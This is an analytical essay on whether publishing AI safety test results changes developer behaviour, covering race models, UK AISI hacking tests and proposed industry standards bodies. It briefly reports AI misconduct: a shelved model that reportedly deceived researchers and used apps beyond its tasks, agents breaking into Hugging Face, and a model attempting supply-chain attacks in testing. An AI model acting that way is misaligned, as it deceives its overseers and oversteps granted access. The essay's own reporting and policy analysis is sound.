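If developers made no hidden fixes, they fixed 14% of the problems. If they quietly fixed half of the others, the share is 57%, and if they fixed them all, it is 100%. The study therefore does not show whether developers usually ignore outside findings. It also does not establish that the outsiders caused all 25 public fixes, since a company can credit a tester for work it had already planned. Some of the later findings were only a few months old when the study appeared, so a slow response to them might not yet have been public.

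The low figure is still a bad sign for competition on safety, even if many developers fix problems in private. A private fix protects users, but buyers can't reward an improvement they don't know about, other developers can't learn from it, and the tester may never find out whether it worked.

Outside work has led to a few published changes, such as OpenAI's revised worst-case test of gpt-oss and Chatbot Arena's "preliminary" label for models that developers had tested privately. In both cases outsiders could identify the problem precisely and the organisation could fix it fairly easily. But the changes improved a safety test and a leaderboard, so in neither case did a developer make a model safer because of an embarrassing published score.

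### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI took a much more costly step because of tests it had run itself. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks.

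No outside tester had published a poor score for GPT-6.1 Astra, and no customer had a chance to reject it. OpenAI may have acted mainly because it thought the model was dangerous. It also had commercial reasons, because few businesses want an agent that lies to them and uses their software without permission. The decision was probably easier because OpenAI still had new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before.

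Outside pressure may also have contributed. The public was already worried about AI agents after the Hugging Face break-in, and another serious incident would have hurt OpenAI badly. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of such incidents. Developers will apparently make real sacrifices for safety when they themselves see a model misbehave or when its misbehaviour becomes news.

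It doesn't follow that internal tests work better than outside ones. The public learns of an internal test only when the company announces it or somebody leaks it, so outsiders can't calculate how often OpenAI finds a serious problem and releases the model anyway. Casper and his colleagues could count the outside findings that drew no public response, but a fair comparison would need the same count for problems that developers found themselves.

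### Who rewards a safer score

Suppose a developer sells $10 billion worth of access to its models each year, and fixing a safety problem would delay its next launch and cost it $300 million in sales. If a poor safety grade would reduce its revenue by 5%, as getting a B instead of an A does for a Los Angeles restaurant, leaving the problem alone would cost the developer $500 million, more than the fix. If buyers cared less and the grade reduced revenue by only 1%, the developer would save $200 million by accepting the bad grade.

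The little evidence on which case is closer to the AI market suggests that many buyers put other things ahead of safety. American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, few of which come with published safety results, and the Pentagon has punished Anthropic for keeping limits on its models. Some businesses may well ask about safety in private negotiations, but that would not appear in public data.

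Buyers who want to reward safety also have trouble recognising it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), whose contributors include people from an AI insurer and a product-testing company, argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. As a partial remedy, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving companies that use a frontier model the findings relevant to their use, without the developer's trade secrets. The same would apply to tests that an insurer or purchasing department requested. This could give results to people who are about to spend money, but if each buyer received a different private report, the public would still have no common score.

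A bad safety score now rarely loses an AI developer money. Insurers could in principle change that by charging higher premiums to companies that use a model that scored badly. Unlike most customers, insurers have specialists who can read a technical report and a direct interest in avoiding claims. But they would need enough data on past accidents to know which test results predict them, as Lie and Tingvall had for cars, and hardly any such data exists for frontier models.

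Even well-informed buyers would probably reward some kinds of safety more than others. A business has good reason to pay for a model that does not leak its data, invent facts or delete its files. It has less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger build a biological weapon, just as car buyers cared less about pedestrians than about themselves. A tester could copy Euro NCAP's merged rating and withhold its top grade from any model that does badly on misuse, so that a developer would have to protect strangers to impress its customers. An insurer's prices would have a similar effect only if the law made policyholders pay for the harm their models do to others.

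## Whether shared results speed up the race for capability

A published test result can also make developers less careful. If it shows that a rival has moved ahead, or is only slightly behind, a developer may decide that it does not have time for another month of safety work. In the best-known analysis of this danger, a short mathematical model, more information makes a race riskier, but the model's assumptions only partly fit AI developers.

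### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; a version appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

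Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team dislikes a rival's win. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only with a safety level below *s* − *D*. The rival therefore compares two payoffs:

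Letting the leader win: *s*(1 − *e*)

Undercutting the leader: just under *s* − *D*

Undercutting is the better choice if *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently if *s* is greater than *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

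With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The rival's payoff is then at most 0.2 whether it loses or undercuts the leader on safety, so it has no reason to cut its precautions. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.6, the rival's payoff would have been 0.3 from losing and almost 0.4 from undercutting. With an enmity of 1, the leader must lower its safety level to 0.2 to keep the rival from undercutting it, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%.

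The units are arbitrary, but the formula shows that a leader can be safer if its lead grows or if losing matters less to its rival. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this case to study promises by AI developers to share extremely large profits. Such a promise would reduce enmity, because the losers would gain something from the winner's success.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

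Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability decides most races, but when µ is small, a team can gain a lot by cutting its precautions. The table shows the chance of disaster in a race between two teams, calculated from their formulas.

| Enmity | µ | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
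|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is safest when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, because a team then gains little from a small cut in safety. With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, cutting safety from 1 to 0.9 raises a team's chance of winning by only about five percentage points. The extra risk in the races it would have won anyway slightly outweighs that gain. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is low. When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close, even if both are very capable.

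The paper's abstract states that danger rises the more the teams know, but the paper also describes an exception. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 0.5, publishing both teams' capabilities lowers the chance of disaster from 78% to 67%. This matters for shared testing because frontier developers already know a good deal about their own models, so they mainly learn about their rivals' models from a common test. In the race model, that knowledge can either raise or reduce the danger.

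The effect also depends on what the test finds. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that learns it is ahead by only 0.05 can maintain a safety level of only 0.1, whereas a leader that is ahead by 0.5 or more can be completely safe. In a later model of technology races, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager also found that information about rivals leads teams to take fewer risks if they turn out to be far apart and more if they turn out to be close. The leading American AI developers are often close in capability, so publishing their scores may well do more harm than the averages in the table suggest.

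### How real races differ

The teams in the race model learn about each other's capabilities but never see each other's precautions. Real testers can examine safeguards too, which could change the result. Suppose enmity is 0.5, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and each team can see the other's precautions and respond before the race ends. The leader chooses complete safety, a level of 1, and the rival chooses 0.9, so the leader is winning. If the rival cuts its safety to 0.7, it moves ahead, but the leader can then drop to 0.85 and win. The rival would have done better to stay at 0.9, because its cut only made a disaster more likely and lowered its expected payoff from 0.5 to about 0.43.

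This works only if somebody checks both teams' safety often and the leader has time to react. AI testing is far from meeting these conditions, since outsiders can rarely compare developers' safety results and many reports appear only after a model's launch.

The race in the model also ends with the first success, whereas AI developers release several models a year and regularly overtake one another. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with many rounds of development. Safe developers pay an extra cost and progress more slowly, while unsafe ones risk a disaster that harms only themselves. Whether safe or unsafe conduct prevails depends partly on how long the race is likely to take.

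*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied how people behave in such a race. In each round of a two-player game, an unsafe choice brought a higher immediate payoff and faster progress, but increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players who fell behind turned to unsafe choices. A public ranking might therefore do the most damage among the developers near the bottom. These developers matter little in the original race model, where only the winner can cause a disaster. But the participants had no regulators or customers to worry about, so the experiment is weak evidence of how companies would behave.

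Rivals also learn a great deal without shared testing. They can buy access to released models and run their own tests, and developers announce new abilities themselves. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review, argues that announcements of breakthroughs pressure competitors to release models quickly and cut short planned safety evaluations. A tester's report adds most to that pressure when it covers something rivals cannot see from outside, such as an unreleased model or the speed of a company's research, which METR's assessment of Anthropic covered.

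Developers sometimes slow down. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. It also made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, although this required about 20% more computing power. The race model can explain this, because a team with a comfortable lead has room to be careful. OpenAI may also just have feared another accident more than it feared its competitors.

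### When secrecy is the greater danger

Some later work suggests that hiding capabilities can make a race harder to slow. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold and share the risk of a disaster. The firms can keep racing indefinitely only if the risk is low. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, presumably because neither can tell whether the other is holding back.

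This does not contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who studied teams that act independently. Teams that want to agree to hold back need to know more about each other, and Armstrong and colleagues warned that secrecy could get in the way of the trust such agreements require. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages developers to hide their progress and makes it harder for them to cooperate on safety research.

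OpenAI has started to publish information about capability in the hope of making restraint easier. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), the company proposed shared safety standards for increasingly capable AI. It argued that a developer can lose ground if it alone holds back, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). To help create a common measure of progress, it also published changes over time in its models' perplexity, which measures how well they predict text.

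The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing a similar curve for its own models. But Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic founder, pointed out that each company tests on its own code, so the two scales are not comparable. Perplexity also doesn't capture abilities that a model gains late in training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same perplexity, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Kaplan warned that limiting only the early stage of training would lead developers to scale up reinforcement learning instead, which might be more dangerous.

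A shared tester could solve the first problem by running the same hidden text through every company's models, but it would also need other tests to solve the second. If the developers then failed to agree on any limit, they would still have a much clearer view of who was ahead.

### A hacking test that is also a ranking

A warning about danger can reveal which models are strongest, as happened with Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network, working with the security firm SpecterOps. The institute had planted a weak path for models to find in earlier networks, but not in this one. The models had to break in without human help.

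| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that these figures do not describe the public versions, because the institute tested all three models with their hacking safeguards off. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Even so, the models got into a network that follows many good security practices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience.

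Companies that defend networks need to know how much such an attack costs, because a price of $168 would deter few criminals who got hold of an unprotected model. A security company can use the same figure to find the model that offers the best value, and a rival developer can use it as a target to beat. The institute could not have hidden the figure from competitors without also hiding it from defenders.

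The AI Security Institute tested only OpenAI's models and expects to test other companies' later, so the results do not show that OpenAI leads its rivals. In an earlier comparison across companies, in April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier simulated attack called "The Last Ones". It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had the next-best result.

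OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same attack within weeks, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* presented this as one company catching up with a competitor. OpenAI could hardly have trained GPT-5.5 that quickly, so the April report probably did not cause it to catch up. According to the same article, UK AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly comes from general improvements in programming and autonomy, which ordinary customers also want.

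A tester can limit what rivals learn by choosing when to publish. Constantin reports that UK AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, before its release, but published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. By then competitors could study the released model themselves, although not with its safeguards off. The disadvantage of the delay is that defenders also had to wait for the results.

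### Danger as a selling point

Developers advertise their models' hacking ability. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber, which the company launched on 5 November 2026 as a product for cybersecurity work. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of the ability to exploit software flaws, when OpenAI released it.

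A danger rating can also read as praise for the product. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, explained that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". UK AISI's results later supported that rating. A security company that wants to find flaws in its own software before criminals do might well see the rating as a reason to use Astra.

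But the rating disrupted OpenAI's work. The company had paused work on Astra when it first suspected that the model might reach the Critical level, and it then had to add stronger safeguards. It could have gained publicity with less disruption. There is also no clear sign that OpenAI has used the Zero Energy result to sell its models, though it may not need to, since others have publicized the result. UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X that the models "blew through" the test, and Constantin's headline repeated the phrase.

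### When a rival has weaker safeguards

A shared test could also affect the safeguards a developer requires of itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards the company's most dangerous models need. It defines "High" capability as significantly increasing existing risks of severe harm, and "Critical" capability as creating a new kind of threat. If another developer builds a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require".

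OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this. It must also judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to show that they are.

The argument for such a clause is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent little harm if attackers can already get everything they want from a rival's unprotected model. The clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) asked Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, for comment. One worry is that a single careless company could lower standards everywhere. Suppose a common test rated safeguards from 0 to 10, and OpenAI scored 8 while a rival scored 3. OpenAI could not drop to 3, but it could drop to 4 if it judged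 that this added little risk. If other developers with similar clauses did the same, they would all end up just above the weakest.

A tester could trigger this without meaning to. A report that a highly capable model from another company had poor safeguards would give OpenAI much of the confirmation that the clause requires. An accurate warning about one developer could then lead to weaker safeguards at another. The Zero Energy report could not have had this effect on its own, even if it had covered a rival's model, because the institute switched the safeguards off and did not measure how well they worked.

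A common test could also stop OpenAI from using the clause too readily, by showing that the rival's model was much less capable. If that model could do no more than GPT-5.6 Sol, which never broke into Zero Energy, the rival's weak safeguards would be a poor reason to relax those on GPT-6.2 Astra. And if a tester examined both companies' safeguards in the same way, outsiders could check whether OpenAI's were stronger without relying on the judgment of OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in finding its competitor careless.

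The framework covers systems that a rival develops as well as those it releases, although the shorter summary OpenAI published mentions only release. An embedded evaluator might be one of the few outsiders able to confirm what a rival had built but not released. METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could learn something at one company that would let the other relax its safeguards. It would normally have to keep this confidential, which is another reason for strict barriers between its teams.

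OpenAI can also take rivals into account less openly. Its internal safety group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not require OpenAI to say so publicly each time this affects the decision. Published tests would at least show outsiders what OpenAI could have known about its competitors at the time.

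The clause may soon change. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks from AI, but Constantin reports that in August the company announced it was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building. The new version could require an outside tester to confirm that the rival has the capability and that its safeguards are weak before OpenAI relaxes its own.

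## Test bodies run by the competitors themselves

OpenAI's framework leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival has been careless. Outsiders would have less reason to distrust that judgement if it came from a body that all the leading developers recognised. But if the developers run the body, they decide how strict it is. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning such a body, after the heads of all three called for common rules in the summer of 2026.

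### The Hassabis proposal

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, calling for an American standards body for the most capable AI models. He bases the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms. Those firms fund it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Hassabis wants the AI industry to provide most of the new body's money too, because the body would have to hire leading experts and pay for a lot of computing power. He told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, that independent members should hold most of the board seats and that he hoped the body could start work before the end of the year.

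The body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold for each. A model that reached the thresholds would count as "frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. All other models would be exempt, including those of most startups and universities.

Benchmarks measure what a model can do more directly than its size or cost does, but developers can influence the scores. A company that wanted to avoid a review could tune a model to score just below the threshold. Hassabis expects companies to want to qualify instead, because he thinks the "frontier" label would carry prestige. Even then, a model would earn the label by being powerful, whether or not it was safe.

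At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that AI agents deceive people or get around their safeguards. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Thirty days is enough for many automated tests. In UK AISI's tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra's median attempt to break into Zero Energy took less than two days. But an investigation like METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic would not fit, and a review that close to release would come too late for problems that arise during internal use.

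Hassabis proposes that the body update its tests perhaps every quarter and drop those that have become too easy. Developers would help design the first tests, and the body would later write held-out tests. This order makes sense because much of the expertise is inside the companies. But the early results would be the easiest to game, and the government would presumably use those results to decide whether the tests worked well enough to be made compulsory.

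Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. This would address the fear that a company that slows down alone will lose to its rivals. He does not say what would trigger a slowdown or who would decide. An agreement among competitors to slow down also raises legal problems that shared tests do not.

### Amodei's and Altman's alternatives

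Anthropic's Dario Amodei had made a stricter proposal in June in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The essay compares frontier models to aircraft and bases its plan on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An outside tester would have to examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could bring about the other three dangers sooner. If a model posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, the government could block its release.

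Amodei would also accept private testers that the government authorises and inspects, although his plan is often summarised as a federal agency. He and Hassabis therefore disagree less about who should run the tests than about what should happen at first when a model fails. Hassabis's plan would initially let the developer release the model anyway.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objected that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for their queues. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he expected models to wait a long time for approval while Chinese developers faced no such delay.

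OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an international version in the Financial Times on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the American-led forum would set standards, analyse models' abilities and risks, and give access to the technology to countries and companies that followed the rules. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, as one example. The article points out that inspectors can visit an enrichment plant but have little way of seeing from outside what a company is training in a data centre.

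| Proposal | Model | What it would cover | Power at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | FINRA | Models that reach benchmark thresholds | None over release; reviews are voluntary |
| Amodei | FAA | Models above a threshold of computing power | The government can block a release |
| Altman | International Atomic Energy Agency, among others | Countries and companies that take part | The forum can withhold access to the technology |

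Hassabis's plan attracted the widest support. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among its supporters and reports that Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Even Sacks thought it better than direct government regulation. But companies can easily praise a voluntary scheme that the industry pays for, because doing so commits them to very little. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with volunteers but wanted a precise timetable for making the scheme compulsory.

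### From private talks to a planned authority

The White House initially considered a body of this kind. According to Kahn, Bloomberg reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version that the SEC would oversee. By early September, officials were weighing it against a voluntary ratings scheme like the one American film studios run, according to a Politico report cited in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026).

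Neither became policy. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. 李, summarising an account from unnamed sources, writes that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported in mid-September that the three companies had begun their discussions before Amodei's public call on 12 September for developers to coordinate testing and auditing.

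The companies have confirmed very little of what followed. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) names Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, as the executive who confirmed the cooperation.

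Everything else about the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, including its name and the plan to launch it by early 2027, comes from unnamed people. They told The Information that it would operate without government oversight, a large departure from Hassabis's essay. They expect it to support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and set qualifications for independent auditors. It would also turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, so people could check whether a company had kept them.

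The sources differ slightly on how far the search for leaders has gone. 金融界 reports that the companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about becoming chief executive. 李 lists him among several candidates, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and says the companies had not yet approached all of them.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, is on the list of possible scientific advisers. She would bring valuable experience, but METR could then be helping to write the qualifications it and its competitors would need. Paul Christiano, another candidate, sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI.

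SAFA's working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members think CAISI lacks the resources for increasingly complex evaluations and want SAFA to provide more. That could give developers a tester with more staff and computers, but a developer might cite a lenient SAFA review as a reason to decline a tougher one from CAISI. SAFA would also become an obvious target for spies if it received unreleased models from every leading company. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect any common testing body with such access to be among the most valuable espionage targets in the world.

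Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already have a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Someone who had worked with it told The Information that companies and politicians sometimes respond to public worry by founding another organisation, which may not solve the problem. SAFA's founders had not set out its powers to enforce its standards when Stan wrote about the plan on 28 September, and until they do, SAFA will be open to the same criticism.

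### Opposition from Meta and Nvidia

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called Trump in the week of 17 August to raise concerns about a national AI regulator, according to a Politico report that Constantin describes. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reports that Zuckerberg advised the president against a standards body. 李 attributes much of the executive order's failure to Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

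In public remarks on 14 September, Huang called predictions that AI could destroy humanity "irresponsible" and said they had no basis in science. He was not discussing SAFA, though someone who believes this would probably see little need for it. The claim that he helped to block the executive order rests on unnamed sources.

Both men accepted a looser arrangement, the White House accord of 29 September, which Meta and Nvidia signed. Zuckerberg may have helped to start it. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), published by Semafor, cites a source who said Zuckerberg had begun thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. Constantin sees a pattern in which Washington proposes binding reviews, then makes them voluntary after hearing from the industry. The events fit this pattern, but the administration had its own objections to regulation and might have made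 the reviews voluntary even without a call from Zuckerberg.

Nvidia and Meta have commercial reasons to dislike the plan. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, so a coordinated slowdown could reduce its sales. Meta would probably escape SAFA's first round of evaluations, according to 李, but could come under its standards once its models became capable enough. It would then have to follow rules written by three of its competitors. Meta could reasonably object to that, even if it would also prefer to have no rules at all.

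### A standard that is too weak or too costly

The founders of a standards body may choose a standard they already meet. Suppose three member companies score 6, 7 and 8 out of 10 for their safeguards, and each votes only for a pass mark at or below its own score. If all three must agree, the pass mark cannot exceed 6 and nobody has to improve. If two votes are enough, it can reach 7, and the company that scored 6 has to improve. Only directors from outside the three companies would have a reason to vote for 9.

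This is the argument for an independent majority on the board, which Hassabis supports and FINRA has. But a majority may not be enough. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which a board's public members gradually acquire interests closer to the industry's. Testers who depend on developers face similar pressure.

FINRA's record gives some reason for concern. Kahn reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerage firms as "restricted" but did not use it in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises firms involved in securities lawsuits, looked at public records and found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG's business benefits from complaints against brokers, and FINRA may have had information that SLCG lacked. But Brad Bennett, who once ran FINRA's enforcement department, thinks its fines are too low and says some large brokerages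 find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to follow the rules. The SEC oversees FINRA, so an AI body with no supervisor could well be more lenient.

A standard can also be too demanding for companies outside the group. If the tests, paperwork and security rules cost each developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a startup with $40 million in revenue would spend half. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that the three largest developers already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them.

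Open-weight developers could have trouble even if they had plenty of money. Amodei wants the government to be able to reverse a release as well as block it. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Requiring developers to be able to withdraw their models would therefore effectively ban open-weight frontier models. The safety argument for such a rule is serious, because attackers can also remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. The rule would also remove some of the three companies' cheapest competitors. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, treats removing competitors as the purpose of Amodei's plan, but its only evidence of his motive is that Anthropic would benefit.

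A standard can have both faults at once. In the example above, a pass mark of 6 would require no improvement from the three founders but would exclude a newcomer that scored 5.

Supporters can fairly answer that Hassabis's plan would not cover most small companies. His board would also include representatives of open-source developers. How long the exemption lasted would depend on how the body updated its thresholds. If it left them unchanged, cheaper models would soon pass them, as the rapid progress of Chinese open-weight developers suggests. If it raised them each time the best models improved, only a few companies would ever need a review, but some models that would have been considered dangerous enough to test a year earlier would escape one.

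Supporters can reply to the charge of leniency that the founders have a selfish reason to be strict. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, politicians and journalists questioned the whole industry, so each company has an interest in preventing the others' accidents. Developers also understand their models better than any government office does. Both points are sound, but they are better reasons to give the companies a part in the work than to give them control of the standard.

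For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the work. Only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards. AI companies would pay for shared testing software, perhaps through MLCommons, and public-interest organisations would run the evaluations. The companies would also promise money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad report. This design deals with the conflict of interest much better than the reported plan for SAFA, but it would need a donor or a legislature to fund the standards, and nobody has yet offered to.

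### How three older industry bodies have worked

Competitors in other industries have tried to police themselves, with very different results. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspectors, who include staff on loan from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the heads of all the utilities at a private meeting, so an executive whose plant is badly run must face peers who know it. The industry's mutual insurer also uses the grades to set premiums.

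Joseph Rees described how this works in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, whose title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident anywhere could close all their plants. Rees also showed the limits of peer pressure. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did not fix the problems. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the top executives soon left. INPO's warnings carried much more weight once the government had closed the plant.

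American nuclear plants became considerably more reliable in the two decades after INPO's founding. Government regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so INPO does not account for all of the improvement.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began in the United States in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main trade association required its members to adopt codes on pollution, safety and relations with their neighbours. In the programme's first decade, the association did not require outside inspections and had no real penalty for members that ignored the codes.

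Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic releases that factories had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996, and compared factories of similar size in the same line of business. Members of Responsible Care reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. Companies with relatively poor records had been more likely to join, which suggests some wanted the programme's good name more than its advice. The study was observational, and members may have differed from other companies in ways the data did not capture, but it does not support the idea that the codes made members cleaner.

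Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that plants owned by Responsible Care members released more toxic air pollution than comparable plants but had fewer accidents. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. Carmakers similarly put their customers before pedestrians, and a body run by AI developers might also give less weight to harm that falls on outsiders. The American trade association later added outside certification to Responsible Care, so these findings apply to an earlier, weaker version of the programme.

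Antivirus companies and testing laboratories founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) in 2008. Of the three, it is the closest to part of SAFA's plan because it sets standards for the people who test products, as SAFA would for auditors. Its testing standard asks laboratories to tell vendors about a test in advance and let them comment. This can prevent mistakes, but it also gives the companies under test some influence over how the test works.

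In September 2018, the American testing company NSS Labs sued AMTSO and three security vendors (CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET). It alleged that the vendors had used AMTSO to organise a boycott of testers that did not follow the standard. AMTSO denied this, and NSS Labs later dropped the case, so no court decided who was right. SAFA could face the same accusation if its members agreed to admit only auditors it had certified.

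| Body | What it examines | What a poor performer faces | Government power behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
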